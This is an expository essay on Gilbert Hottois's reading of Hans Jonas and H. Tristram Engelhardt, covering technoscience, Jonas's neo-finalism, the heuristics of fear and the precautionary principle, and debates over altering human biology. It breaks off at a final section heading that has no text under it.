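# Gilbert Hottois on Hans Jonas, H. Tristram Engelhardt and the ethics of responsibility

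## Who was Gilbert Hottois, and why did he read Jonas and Engelhardt together?

Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) was a Belgian philosopher who taught at the Université libre de Bruxelles and wrote about language, technology and bioethics. Many readers know him for the term "technoscience", by which he meant modern science and technology taken as a single activity that remakes the world rather than only describing it. In most of his work he asked what this activity would eventually make of human beings, and whether anyone could judge the result by ethical standards. In 1993 he edited a book on two philosophers who had answered that question in opposite ways. Hans Jonas, a German-born thinker who taught in New York, held that nature itself gives us a duty to keep humanity in existence. H. Tristram Engelhardt, an American physician and philosopher, held that people who disagree about the good share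 no such duty, and that only consent gives them authority over one another.

### Technoscience

Hottois came to his subject through science fiction. His Brussels colleague Jean-Noël Missa recounts in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* (2022) that Hottois began reading it at ten or twelve, and that books by Stanisław Lem, Arthur C. Clarke and Carl Sagan influenced the last part of his 1976 doctoral thesis. The thesis was about philosophers' excessive interest in language. Hottois wanted to know why the leading philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s had, as he thought, nothing to say about the technical transformation of human life.

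His answer centred on what he called "secondariness", philosophers' shift from discussing things to discussing language. Jean-Yves Goffi (1988), in *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique*, illustrates the habit with a metal bar. A physicist says that heat causes the bar to expand, and the philosopher asks what the physicist means by "cause". In this mild form, which Hottois found in Bertrand Russell and A. J. Ayer, the philosopher still discusses the world, but through the scientist's words. Hottois found a more extreme form among the heirs of phenomenology and hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), who held that being is language or that everything is dialogue. He read both forms as symptoms of a retreat. Science had taken over the description of reality and technology was starting to alter the speaking animal that philosophers had claimed to understand, so philosophers withdrew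 into language, the one subject still left to them. He even called philosophy schizophrenic, at least as a metaphor.

Hottois used the word "technoscience" in making this diagnosis. Guchet (2011), in *Les technosciences*, credits him with inventing it and dates his regular use of it to the mid-1970s. Hottois complained that philosophers of science from the Vienna Circle to Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn had treated science as the production of theories. Even Gaston Bachelard, who took laboratory instruments seriously, regarded them as theory in material form. Hottois wanted philosophers to look at practices and equipment as well. He did not coin the word as an accusation, but in France, as Guchet notes, it now often suggests that economic and industrial interests dominate science, and journalists and activists use it more than philosophers of science do.

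Goffi objects to the concept of technoscience. To treat science and technology as one thing, Hottois had to explain away pure research, which looks like an attempt to understand the world, not to change it. He argued that its purity is mathematical, and that doing mathematics is manipulating signs in a way that helps people manipulate things. Goffi recognises this as instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for prediction and do not describe anything, and he thinks it is at best contestable. Darwin's theory of evolution is the standard example of a theory whose power to explain does not match its power to predict. And if physics were only a formalism, nobody could write a popular book about it. Goffi concludes that if theory remains distinct from technique, there is strictly speaking no technoscience.

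The objection weakens the claim that theory has vanished from science more than it weakens Hottois's ethical worry. That worry depends only on the weaker premise that research now produces ways of changing human beings, even if researchers also come to understand more.

### The symbolic and the operative

Hottois made his name with *Le signe et la technique* ("The Sign and Technology", 1984, reissued in 2018), a digest of his thesis with a preface by Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society. Its central contrast is between symbolic and operative ways of dealing with the human condition. Human beings have always responded to birth, illness and death symbolically, with stories, rites, laws and arguments that give the condition meaning but do not physically change it. An operative approach treats the same condition as a set of processes that happen to run one way but that people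 could change.

Hottois's own example is psychoanalysis, in which the analyst prescribes nothing and gets the patient to speak, so the whole treatment takes place in language. Goffi compares this with drug research from the early 1980s. Phencyclidine, or PCP, began as a veterinary anaesthetic and produces states that clinicians could not distinguish from sudden-onset schizophrenia. Both conditions seemed to involve the neurotransmitter dopamine, and doctors hoped the drug would help them learn how the illness works chemically. A treatment that regulates dopamine does not require the patient to understand or say anything. Goffi calls that kind of intervention inhuman, in the sense that it bypasses culture altogether, and also much more effective.

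Most philosophers had assumed that technology, however powerful, remains a means to human ends. Hottois called this assumption anthropocentric instrumentalism, according to *L'accompagnamento filosofico alle tecnoscienze*, a Padua thesis on his work (Vacca, 2008). In its most ambitious version, Marxism, technology gradually removes whatever prevents humanity from becoming what it essentially is. Hottois replied that this works only if that essence doesn't change in the meantime. In *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien* ("For an Ethics in a Technological Universe"), a short book also from 1984, he wrote that man can be the measure of technoscience only if it does not affect him. But technoscience does affect him. Goffi gives an example in a footnote. If a drug stopped ageing for good, most of what philosophers from Plato to Heidegger wrote about mortality would become as opaque to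 its users as rock formations are to a non-geologist, because they would no longer share the experience those books are about.

Hottois also did not think that technology was heading anywhere in particular. He compared its growth to biological evolution, in which mutations occur when they can and serve no goal. Nobody observing the first upright walkers on the steppe could have predicted how they would evolve, and Hottois thought we are equally unable to predict how technology will have changed us in a million years.

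This led Hottois to doubt ethics itself. Missa summarises the doubt with a phrase from Nietzsche, saying that the categories of ethics are "human, all too human". If people do everything that technology permits, they may turn our species into one with no moral experience at all. It is unclear what right we would have to judge such beings by criteria that come from our own form of life. Even if we could predict exactly what our descendants will be like, we still wouldn't know whether our standards apply to them.

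Hottois considered simply saying yes to the "blind and mute" production of the future, which he called black transcendence, but he rejected this. Goffi describes Hottois's attitude in 1984 as resistance without illusions. Hottois defended the possibility of having any moral sensibility at all, not a particular moral code, and his criterion was whether an authentically human life on earth could continue. Goffi admits that such a life is hard to define, beyond saying that it requires more than the survival of the biological species.

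This criterion is very close to Jonas, whom Hottois later criticized. Frogneux and Franzini Tibaldeo (2019) point out in *Image et corps vivant* that Jonas used the expression "authentically human life" in his own imperative. In 1984, Hottois still lacked a foundation, an argument that the duty to preserve such a life holds whatever anyone wants or believes.

### The move to bioethics

Hottois's theoretical doubts made him an unlikely recruit to practical ethics, and Missa traces his move into the field to a political accident. Wivina Demeester, the Belgian state secretary for public health, was planning a national conference for 1987 on bioethics in the 1990s, and she wanted every religious, ideological and linguistic camp in the country to take part. Only the Catholic universities had done serious work on the subject, so she looked for a secular figure and asked Hottois, who accepted.

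Hottois centred *Le signe et la technique* on a theoretical question, what will have become of man in a million years. In *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, he raised a practical one, what are we going to do with man? In 1986 he and Charles Susanne founded an interdisciplinary centre for bioethics research at the Brussels university. In 1990 he published *Le paradigme bioéthique*, subtitled "An Ethics for Technoscience", which Legault (1993) reviewed in the Quebec journal *Philosophiques*. He sat on Belgium's national bioethics committee from the mid-1990s and also served on the European group that advises the European Commission on the ethics of science and new technologies.

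Hottois used the idea of "symbolic accompaniment" to reconcile this with his doubt that ethics could judge the technological future. He thought that philosophers and committees could not steer technoscience from outside by a fixed idea of the human, but could keep talking, interpreting and making rules as it developed. Vacca quotes a 1996 dictionary article in which Hottois describes a spiral in which what people imagine encourages some lines of research, the research opens new possibilities, and these change what people imagine. Ethics, on this account, is the attempt to regulate that exchange. Missa reports a more practical version, in which the task is to negotiate the coming changes so that they cause as little suffering and allow as much flourishing as possible. Where people disagreed, Hottois preferred pragmatic consensus, meaning that they agree on what to do but keep their different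 reasons for it.

Neither the spiral nor the consensus provides a foundation, and the work in bioethics made this harder to ignore. A conference or committee that includes both Catholics and secular humanists has to decide whether any of its conclusions bind people who reject the premises. Jonas and Engelhardt had each written a book that bears on this question.

### Two opposed thinkers

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German Jew who left Germany when the Nazis took power, served in the British army during the war and then settled in the United States, according to the Académie de Besançon's *La bioéthique de Hans Jonas* (2022). His *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* appeared in 1979, in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984 and in French in 1990. Its principle of responsibility requires us to act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth. Jonas wanted to base this duty on something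 firmer than preference, and he based it on purposes that he believed exist in nature itself. Hottois calls this claim neo-finalism in *Une analyse critique du néo-finalisme dans la philosophie de H. Jonas* (1994). Jonas also advised imagining the worst outcome first to find out what needs protecting, a method he called the "heuristics of fear". The French translation more or less created his French-speaking public. According to Frogneux and Franzini Tibaldeo, his study of ancient Gnosticism had been available in French since 1977, but philosophers had hardly noticed it, so most of them met Jonas as a moralist. Some sharply attacked his use of fear, his criticism of representative democracy and his conservatism.

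H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. (1941–2018) held degrees in both medicine and philosophy and taught in Houston, Texas. He published *The Foundations of Bioethics* in 1986 and a heavily revised edition in 1996. In much of the book, Engelhardt argues that secular reason cannot establish any full morality for everyone. To prove that one ranking of goods is correct, say liberty above security, a philosopher needs a standard for comparing them, and choosing that standard already takes a moral position. "Moral strangers", people who do not share enough premises to settle their disputes by argument, are left with the principle of permission, by which authority over others comes only from their consent. Engelhardt became an Orthodox Christian in the early 1990s and believed that members of a religious community can share a rich moral life, though he denied that they can prove it to outsiders.

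Jonas and Engelhardt would disagree about a group of adults who agreed to alter themselves until their way of life was no longer recognisably human, without harming anyone who had not agreed. For Jonas, their agreement would not make the project permissible, because the duty to preserve humanity does not depend on anyone's consent. Engelhardt might find the project appalling as a Christian, but he would still say that a secular state has no authority to forbid it.

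Jonas and Engelhardt had a professional connection. The bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Hans Jonas* page lists Jonas's 1977 essay "The Concept of Responsibility", which came out two years before his book. In the subtitle he described it as a search for the foundations of an ethics suited to the present age. The essay appeared in *Knowledge, Value and Belief*, a collection that Engelhardt and Daniel Callahan edited, from the Hastings Center, the American bioethics institute.

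### The books of 1993

The title of Hottois's own collection, *Aux fondements d'une éthique contemporaine* ("At the Foundations of a Contemporary Ethics"), is very close to the subtitle of that essay, though he may not have had it in mind. The Paris publisher Vrin published the 250-page book in 1993, with the subtitle "H. Jonas et H. T. Engelhardt en perspective". Hottois wrote the introduction, some twenty pages of "critical observations" on both authors.

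Several of the following chapters cover the main parts of Jonas's system. Franck Tinland writes on the need for a new philosophy of nature. Jacques Dewitte writes on the refutation of nihilism, which Jonas understands as the view that nature contains no values or purposes, so human will is their only source. Dominique Janicaud writes on a "critical farewell to utopias". Bernard Sève discusses fear as both a method of discovery and a means of persuasion, a pairing that suggests a difficulty for Jonas.

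The later chapters have broader titles. Franco Volpi, who later supervised Vacca's thesis, discusses contemporary ethics in the face of technology. Maurice Weyembergh's chapter, "Before and After Virtue", takes its title from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, a well-known account of how modern moral argument broke down. Goffi writes on ethical and political community. Engelhardt's position depends on this distinction, because he expects a shared morality from an ethical community but only peaceful coexistence from a political one. Denis Müller considers the time horizon of ethics and the weight of responsibility, and Fritz Mann considers the role of the sacred.

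Hottois's most detailed attack on Jonas is in a second collection, *Hans Jonas. Nature et responsabilité*, which he and Marie-Geneviève Pinsart edited for Vrin in the same year and which covers Jonas alone. His chapter is a critical analysis of neo-finalism, and his 1994 article in the journal *Laval théologique et philosophique* has the same title. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who grounded ethics in the presuppositions of rational discussion, also contributed a chapter. Müller and René Simon published a third volume on Jonas in Geneva, also in 1993, so French-speaking readers had three collections on him within about three years of the translation.

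Hottois returned to Jonas and Engelhardt in a 1995 article, "Deux réactions bio-éthiques au nihilisme" ("Two Bioethical Reactions to Nihilism"). As the title suggests, he probably read them together because both were responding to the same problem, a culture that no longer agrees on where values come from. Jonas tried to ground values in nature again, while Engelhardt looked for a rule that people could live by without such a basis.

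## Why did Hottois think Jonas's foundation for responsibility fails?

Jonas believed that nihilism had left modern people without a binding reason to keep humanity in existence. If the nihilists are right, humanity has value only because human beings give it value, and they could withdraw it. In his 1994 article, Hottois writes that Jonas therefore had to answer whether humanity is worth the trouble and whether it is free to destroy or remake itself if it wants to. What people care about now can't settle these questions, because a later generation may care about something else, so Jonas turned to nature for an answer.

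### Jonas's argument from nature

Jonas had worked out much of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), a collection of essays on the philosophy of biology, before he used it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He starts from the methodological rule that scientists do not explain natural events by purposes. Jonas accepted this rule, but pointed out that scientists adopted it in advance rather than learning it from experiments. They did so because knowing what causes an event lets them predict and produce it. The rule determines what counts as a scientific explanation, but leaves open whether nature has purposes. Anyone who concludes from it that nature has none is making a metaphysical claim, which is inconsistent if they also think science forbids metaphysics.

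Leibniz had asked why there is something rather than nothing. As Theis explains in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung* (2019), Jonas then asked whether there *should* be something rather than nothing. He answered that only what exists can have value, so the capacity to have value is itself a kind of value, which non-being lacks. He concluded that being is better than non-being and ought to be. Jonas knew that he was deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume had questioned and which philosophers since G. E. Moore have called the naturalistic fallacy. He thought that "is" and "ought" were never separate at this level.

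To connect this to human beings, Jonas looked for purposes in living things, and Theis follows him through several examples. A hammer's purpose is in the mind of whoever makes or uses it. A court of law works as a court only if the judges themselves are trying to do justice, so its purpose is inside it. A cat stalks a mouse in order to eat, though it has no plan in view. It feels hunger, which reflects a shortage in its metabolism. Jonas argued that if the shortage drives the behaviour and the feeling is only a symptom, then any purpose that has an effect must already be in the bodily process, and so there are purposes without a conscious mind.

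Jonas extended his argument to simpler forms of life by a principle of continuity. Even the simplest organism keeps itself distinct from its surroundings and depends on them to stay alive, and Jonas saw in this a first trace of inwardness and freedom. He advised reading lower forms of life in the light of higher ones. Darwin had shown that nature produced human beings, and Jonas thought this kinship should inform our view of nature as well as our view of ourselves. He argued that if nature produced minds, it cannot be wholly foreign to mind. Materialists inferred from the same kinship that human beings are only matter.

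Jonas argued that purposes bring values with them, since whatever an organism pursues is good for that organism. He admitted that these values oblige nobody. Organisms mostly compete, and human beings, who have to act among them, must decide which goods deserve protection. Jonas ranked these goods by the capacity to set purposes freely and consciously, which he thought evolution had been developing all along. Because this capacity is greatest in human beings, he concluded that humanity is nature's highest end. He also held that the human essence is complete, so although individuals have to develop during their lives, the species has no essential improvement to wait for. The resulting duty forbids both redesigning humanity and letting it die out.

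### What Hottois accepts

Bruneault (2010), in *Fondement d'une éthique pour la civilisation technologique*, counts Hottois among the "retrospective" readers of Jonas, who approach all his work through the late ethics and tend to distrust it. The description fits, because Hottois thinks the purpose of neo-finalism is to forbid human beings to alter human beings, and that this practical aim makes the theory suspect from the start. He also objects to Jonas's politics and thinks the prohibitions would stifle the freedom they are supposed to protect. But his suspicion of Jonas's motive does not refute Jonas's argument, and he admits that purposes have a more purely theoretical place in *The Phenomenon of Life*.

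Hottois agrees with Jonas that human beings came from nature, and that if they are akin to nature, nature must also be akin to them. He also agrees that "emergence", the idea that mind simply appears when matter becomes complex enough, can be an empty word. He compares it to the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Accepting these points rules out a simple materialist answer to Jonas, and Hottois does not attempt one.

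### Science without metaphysics

Hottois also accepts that the scientific method is not a metaphysics. He calls the point legitimate but unoriginal, because every philosopher who still hopes to say something about reality makes it. But he thinks Jonas directs it at the wrong people. Anyone who claims that nature is only what physicists describe, even a scientist, is doing bad philosophy, and research does not depend on that claim. A geneticist can alter a genome without believing anything about purposes in nature, so refuting materialism gives the geneticist no reason to stop. For Hottois, technoscience threatens the philosophical picture of humanity by changing things, without needing a rival picture. He thinks Jonas saw this clearly when he wrote about technology but overlooked it when he wrote about science.

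This argument mainly weakens Jonas's hope that a sound foundation would restrain anyone, and does not refute his premise. It also relies on the view of science that Goffi criticised, in which theories are only tools. But a biologist who says that evolution has no goal is usually making a claim about living things, and Jonas had good reason to answer it. According to Theis, Jonas denies only that scientific explanations of nature are complete. Still, this shows at most that scientists cannot rule purposes out, not that there are any.

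### The Earth and the cosmos

Hottois's next objection, a stronger one, is that Jonas's view of nature is too narrow. By "nature" Jonas mostly meant the Earth's nature, which produced human beings and whose resources they can exhaust. Theis confirms this usage and adds that it includes our own bodies. For a physicist, the Earth is a tiny part of nature. Hottois complains that Jonas says little about the immense number of extinct species and the mutations that led nowhere, and that he ignores the possibility of other lines of evolution elsewhere. Above all, Jonas treats evolution as finished. The universe still has billions of years ahead of it, perhaps hundreds of billions, which is at least as long as it took to produce human beings. If humanity was the goal, it is hard to say what the remaining time is for, and humanity's main task would be to preserve itself unchanged through all of it.

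Hottois also sees a contradiction in how Jonas treats evolution. Jonas bases the value of human beings on their being products of evolution, but then removes them from evolution to protect that value. Guchet (2014) raises a similar problem in *L’homme, la technique et la vie dans la philosophie de Hans Jonas*. Jonas rests his ethics on an "image of man" drawn from his philosophy of life, but he seems not to have considered what researchers on human origins had firmly established by the 1970s and 1980s.

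These points count against the claim that humanity is evolution's goal, but a long future probably strengthens the duty to avoid extinction. If humanity dies out soon, whatever people and their descendants might have done in those billions of years will never happen. Hottois objects that Jonas leaves all this time open to human freedom and forbids us to use it, but extinction would prevent its use far more thoroughly. The long future can't supply a foundation for the duty, though, because someone who doubts that human life has any value won't care about being offered more of it. And if intelligent beings live elsewhere, which nobody knows, the universe would lose less by our extinction than Jonas supposed.

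The duty to stay as we are weakens over the very long term. Natural evolution would eventually change human beings even if they never altered their own genes, so preserving the species in its present form would itself require technical intervention.

Jonas also had a more open picture of the cosmos than Hottois allows. Franzini Tibaldeo, in *From Dualism to the Preservation of Ambivalence*, recounts a myth that Jonas told a couple of decades before his ethics. In the beginning God gives up his power and hands himself over to the chance and risk of cosmic history, keeping no means of directing it or guaranteeing its outcome. The appearance of human beings is a turning point in this story but hardly its end, because they can continue it or ruin it. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux also argue that, for Jonas, organisms do more than preserve themselves unaltered, and life is an open process of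 going beyond itself. Both readings make Jonas more plausible as a philosopher of evolution, but they also make it harder to see why he should forbid human beings in principle to go beyond themselves by technical means.

In one passage, Jonas even separates the duty from neo-finalism. Sève (1990), in *Hans Jonas et l'éthique de la responsabilité*, quotes him as saying that humanity, once it exists, has an obligation to go on existing even if blind chance brought it about. Sève asks how anyone can then ground the obligation in nature. The passage protects the duty from Hottois's point about the cosmos, but only because the duty no longer depends on nature's goals.

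### Being and non-being

Hottois thinks Jonas's argument that being is better than non-being is self-defeating. Jonas says that only what exists can have value. But calling being better means calling non-being worse, which gives non-being a value too. Plato met a related difficulty in the *Sophist*, where he had to admit that non-being in some sense is. Hottois concludes that value requires both being and non-being, because we can call a thing better only by contrast with something else. People may then prefer either one, and they may prefer stability to freedom or the reverse. Hottois accepts Jonas's preference for being as a legitimate choice but denies that logic compels it.

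The charge of contradiction is not decisive. Jonas could reply that living people in the existing world make the comparison by imagining an empty one, which would contain nobody who could value anything. His premise that only existing things can be good raises a simpler difficulty. By the same reasoning, only existing things can be bad, so an empty world would also contain no suffering. Existence is a condition of every value, good or bad, and that alone does not make it better than nothing. Even if it did, Jonas would still need a reason to protect human beings in particular, since a lifeless planet also exists.

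Jonas seems to have thought the argument incomplete. Theis shows him falling back on a narrower claim, that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and infinitely superior to any purposeless existence. This claim serves him better because it already favours living things over stones. But he called it an axiom that we know by intuition, and he was unsure whether it was true by definition or was a further claim about the world. In a note he admitted that it resembled an *ad hominem* argument, one that works on the particular people it addresses, because it exploits our spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. Hottois made much the same point fifteen years later as an objection.

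### From experience to nature

Most of the argument depends on the step from human experience to nature. We know from experience what it is like to act for a purpose, and Jonas uses that knowledge to interpret animals, then simple organisms and finally matter. According to Hottois, Jonas here makes the same error he had found in scientism. Materialists turn a method into a claim about reality, and Jonas does the same with a description of experience.

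Hottois explains Jonas's error by comparing phenomenology with science. Phenomenologists, who describe experience as people live it, may reasonably say that the scientific idea of nature is a thin abstraction from something richer, but they give up claims about reality apart from experience. Scientists do make claims about the world before humans existed, but they leave out purpose, will and inwardness. Jonas accepts neither restriction and attributes inwardness to the world before humans. Hottois thinks this leads Jonas to notions on the border of animism and myth, such as a "subjectivity without a subject" in primitive life, or a germ of appetite scattered through countless elementary particles.

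Jonas had a reason for his method, which Frogneux and Franzini Tibaldeo describe as trusting the testimony of experience instead of suspecting it. He rejected any philosophical system that could not account for its own author's thinking. A materialist who argues that thoughts never influence anything, for example, is trying to influence the reader. Hottois's concessions also support Jonas. If human beings belong to nature, then nature contains purposes at least where people act for them, and the word "emergence" does not adequately explain this. It would be strange if other animals had no purposes.

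Theis accepts that organisms pursue ends, but he argues that it is meaningless to attribute purpose to matter, even latent purpose. Jonas himself wavered on this. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he allowed that the first organic molecules may have come together by pure chance, but in the later *Matter, Mind and Creation* he described matter as latent subjectivity from the beginning. He could drop the later claim and still keep much of his account of organisms. As Franzini Tibaldeo presents it, an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep working to exist and can fail. Hottois's objection does little to weaken this more modest view.

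The modest view does not support Jonas's conclusion, because organisms may strive to live without evolution having striven to produce human beings. Anyone who reads simple life as a preparation for freedom and consciousness will inevitably rank free and conscious beings highest. A different measure would give a different ranking. Guchet points out that when Jonas discusses metabolism, plants are the most perfect living things, because they make organic matter directly from minerals, while animals have to get it from other organisms. By that standard, mobility and technology are ways of coping with a defect. Jonas needed a reason to prefer the ranking that puts humanity first, and reading evolution backwards from humanity cannot provide one.

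### The newborn child

In the article, Hottois leaves out the example that Jonas considered the best answer to the naturalistic fallacy. Jonas wrote that a newborn, just by breathing, makes an undeniable claim on the people around it to take care of it. He thought anyone willing to look could see this duty, and Sève quotes him insisting that it would hold even without the support of parental instinct. The duty falls first on the parents. Theis describes it as extending to other people too, because Jonas believed that humanity starts again with every birth and that each child therefore involves us in humanity's continuation.

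Someone who rejects neo-finalism and thinks that evolution and the universe have no purpose can still recognise that somebody must feed the baby. That judgement is more certain than anything Jonas says about matter, so it would be strange to make it depend on his metaphysics. Sève takes a similar view of Jonas's ethics as a whole, finding the imperatives of responsibility convincing but the metaphysics fragile. He worries that an unconvincing foundation will weaken the imperatives.

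The newborn in Jonas's example already exists, but his principle of responsibility chiefly concerns people who are not born yet. Jonas himself held that a child has no right to existence before it exists. He called the newborn both the archetype of responsibility and a counter-example to it, and Sève explains that the child, though it represents the future, is also our contemporary. Our duty to feed and wash this baby does not establish that there must be babies in a thousand years. The example helps Jonas even less on the question of altering human beings, because an infant whose genes somebody had changed would breathe like any other and have the same claim on us.

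Responsibility can also be supported without appealing to purposes in nature. Sève suggests deriving it from Kant, either by combining Kant's prohibition of suicide with the duty to help others, or by extending respect for every other person to people at any future time. In *Ethik der Verantwortung*, Burckhart (2012) starts from discourse ethics, the approach associated with Apel, and argues that whoever asserts something has already taken on responsibility for the assertion. Both approaches most easily support duties toward people who are alive or will be. It is harder to show that there ought to be future people at all, and Jonas thought he needed metaphysics to do so.

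### Proof or option

Hottois calls Jonas's position unjustifiable and "therefore dogmatic", but Jonas was often cautious about what he had shown. Sève notes that even in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas describes his metaphysics of life as reasonable and probable, not certain. Jonas also conceded there that duties to people who do not yet exist might have no justification without religion. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas offered the myth of the self-limiting God as a hypothesis. In a 1985 lecture in Bonn on the ontological grounding of an ethics for the future, Jonas went further and said that his argument could only give rational support to an option and leave thoughtful people to choose it. He added that he had nothing better to offer, though a future metaphysics might. He later included the lecture in a collection whose title includes the phrase "metaphysical conjectures".

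By then Jonas was close to the view Hottois would publish in 1994, that Jonas's philosophy expresses a legitimate choice. They still differed over how far reason can support such a choice. Jonas could say that nobody has a proof of any fundamental norm, and that an option backed by good arguments is more than a preference. That is a fair defence against the charge of dogmatism, but it does not establish the duty he originally wanted, which no later generation could revoke, because people can decline even a well-argued option.

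## Should fear guide decisions about technology?

Jonas based the duty to preserve humanity on nature, not on fear. He used fear to work out what we have to preserve and how cautious we should be. Someone who rejects neo-finalism could therefore still accept the heuristics of fear as a way of thinking about technology. Hottois objected to the heuristics too, mostly because he thought it would harm freedom, research and democratic politics.

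### How fear reveals what we value

Jonas noticed that people usually recognise an evil before they can describe the good it damages. Someone may not think about privacy until they imagine a stranger listening in their bedroom. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas applied this to humanity as a whole. We know what is at stake "only when we know that it is at stake", so he advised imagining distorted forms of human life and noticing what makes us recoil.

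Jonas's example was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a government breeds people for their social rank and keeps them content with a drug. Few of its citizens suffer much, so a reader who finds their world horrible must value something besides comfort, perhaps the ability to choose one's own purposes. Jonas wanted to use invented cases to discover principles that nobody had yet formulated, whereas moral philosophers normally use them to test principles they already hold. The scenario doesn't have to be likely, or even technically possible, for a reader to learn something from it.

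The fear Jonas had in mind takes some effort. Thomas Hobbes had built his politics on the fear of violent death, which people feel without training, and Jonas thought this ordinary fear would probably help prevent nuclear war. He worried more about a gradual catastrophe caused by rising production, consumption and population. Nobody alive today will share the fate of people several centuries from now, so we can read forecasts about them with mere curiosity. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, he had argued that older moralists could ignore such forecasts because they assumed human action had only a short reach. Now, he thought, we have a duty to learn about the distant effects of what we do, and a second duty to let ourselves be moved by them.

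This fear is for other people and differs from panic. Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, compares it with Aristotle's view that both too much fear and too little are faults, and distinguishes fear that leads people to take precautions from fear that paralyses them. Revulsion can be mistaken, since people have been horrified by medical practices that later generations found harmless. Jonas allowed for this. He called fear a useful "first word" in the search for the good, but not the last word, according to Franzini Tibaldeo's *The Heuristics of Fear* (2015).

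### Why the bad forecast comes first

So far this is only a method for finding out what we value. Jonas added a rule for decisions, that when forecasts about a technology conflict, we should give priority to the bad one. His reasons were that the possible harm is enormous and that our power to change the world has outgrown our ability to predict the results. In *De l'intérêt de la sf pour les débats autour des technosciences*, the text of a 2010 lecture on science fiction, Hottois illustrates the difficulty of prediction with an example from Isaac Asimov. Someone in 1880 could easily have imagined the motor car, but would hardly have thought of the traffic jam.

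When we do not know what a technology will do, a gloomy forecast may be as wrong as a cheerful one, but the two mistakes have different consequences. If we are too cautious, we lose or delay a benefit, whereas if we are too bold, there may be nobody left to correct the error. Coronel Tarancón presents Jonas's argument as a comparison between a finite gain and an infinite loss, in which no gain is large enough to justify the bet. Jonas concluded that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He allowed people to risk their own lives, and even regarded dying to save others as a choice in favour of being.

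Jonas used the word "essence" because he thought humanity could be lost without dying out. In a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, he says we should watch over future people's capacity for duty more than their right to happiness. They must be able to hold themselves responsible for something, and he feared that "utopian" technology could take this ability away. On this view, even if Huxley's citizens are happy, their happiness does not make up for losing that ability.

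The argument from irreversible harm is a good one, and Hottois does not refute it. It works best when only one option could end in disaster. But suppose a laboratory wants to study a dangerous virus. The virus might escape, and a ban might leave everyone defenceless against a natural outbreak. To choose, we would have to ask how likely each disaster is, whereas Jonas had hoped that when the stakes were this high, the mere possibility of disaster would be enough to decide the matter.

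Jonas admitted that his rule was one-sided. He appealed to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit, and said that at other times hope and daring should lead. He also defended people who give warnings that don't come true. They speak to prevent the disaster, so "to have been wrong may be their merit." That is fair when the warning led people to act. But no disaster follows an unnecessary alarm either, so the absence of a disaster can't show which warnings were worth heeding.

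### How the precautionary principle differs

Many scholars credit Jonas with the philosophical basis of the precautionary principle, the legal rule that lets governments act against a serious environmental risk before scientists are certain about it. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) thinks the resemblance between Jonas's ethics and the principle is misleading. Jonas never used the German legal term for the principle, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and wrote instead of *Vorsicht* (caution).

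The two rules also treat uncertainty differently. Officials who restrict a pesticide as a precaution weigh the restriction's benefits against its drawbacks and expect to tighten or lift it as the evidence improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty about large technologies would never go away, and he wanted an absolute duty that did not depend on further studies. His strictest rule is also narrower, covering only threats to humanity as a whole, so it would not apply to most pesticides.

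Bertrand Guillaume prefers Jonas because he thinks the legal rule is too weak for the dangers we now face. However, being able to revise a measure has the advantage of letting people discover that they feared the wrong thing. Revision can't help with extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This suggests keeping Jonas's absolute rule for the few cases where the threat to humanity is plausible and using ordinary precaution for the rest. Much of Hottois's criticism is about what happens when people apply the absolute rule more widely.

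### Freedom and self-alteration

In his 1994 article, Hottois accepts part of the rule. He agrees that it is consistent to demand that the capacity to set purposes freely, which Jonas prized most, not destroy itself, either directly or by ruining the natural environment it needs. But he objects that it is very hard to tell which uses of freedom would do this. If we ban everything that frightens us without knowing, we risk stifling the freedom we wanted to save.

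Hottois adds that humanity has never simply been what nature made it. Human beings have always had a history, and they have intervened in their own evolution, mostly without realising it. For example, people kept cattle for milk, and over thousands of years many of their descendants became able to digest milk as adults. Hottois concludes that a free being has to accept the risk of losing itself, and that a humanity determined to avoid all risk might lose itself even more surely.

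Jonas has a reasonable answer to part of this. Early farmers changed themselves but could not have wiped out the species, and Jonas thought modern technology had changed the situation by making that possible. He did not ask people to avoid all risk. At the end of his book he wrote that the time for headlong progress was over, but not the time for "guarded progress". Hottois offers no evidence that such caution is more dangerous than boldness. His point about risk still holds in cases like the virus, where doing nothing could also be fatal, and it would also apply to anyone who banned whole technologies without considering the harm a ban could do.

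Hottois's objection about human nature is more fundamental, and it relies on his contrast between the symbolic and the operative. He says that Jonas allows people to improve their material conditions and to respond symbolically to being mortal, but not to change the human condition biologically. Hottois thinks this leaves out something essential, because human beings have always been ambivalent about their condition and part of them wishes to escape it in fact as well as in imagination. Jonas therefore forbids something that human beings want, even though he claims to protect the whole human being.

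Jonas also thought ambivalence was essential, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage Coronel Tarancón quotes, Jonas says that human beings have always been both noble and base, and that abolishing this ambiguity would abolish their unfathomable freedom. He feared reformers who wanted to produce a new and better kind of person. Hottois and Jonas therefore agree that we should protect an ambivalent, free being, but disagree about whether its freedom includes changing its own biology.

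Jonas's own standard does not support a general ban on altering human biology. If what matters is the capacity to set purposes and take responsibility, a drug that keeps people docile plainly threatens it. But a genetic change that protected people against an inherited disease would leave that capacity intact, and might give them more years to use it. Jonas could reply that we don't know all the effects of such a change and that later generations could not easily undo it. This is a good reason to go slowly, test thoroughly, and perhaps avoid some changes, but it does not show that altering human biology is wrong in itself. Hottois's objection therefore succeeds against the general ban, but not against a ban on changes that would damage people's ability to choose.

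### Freedom of research

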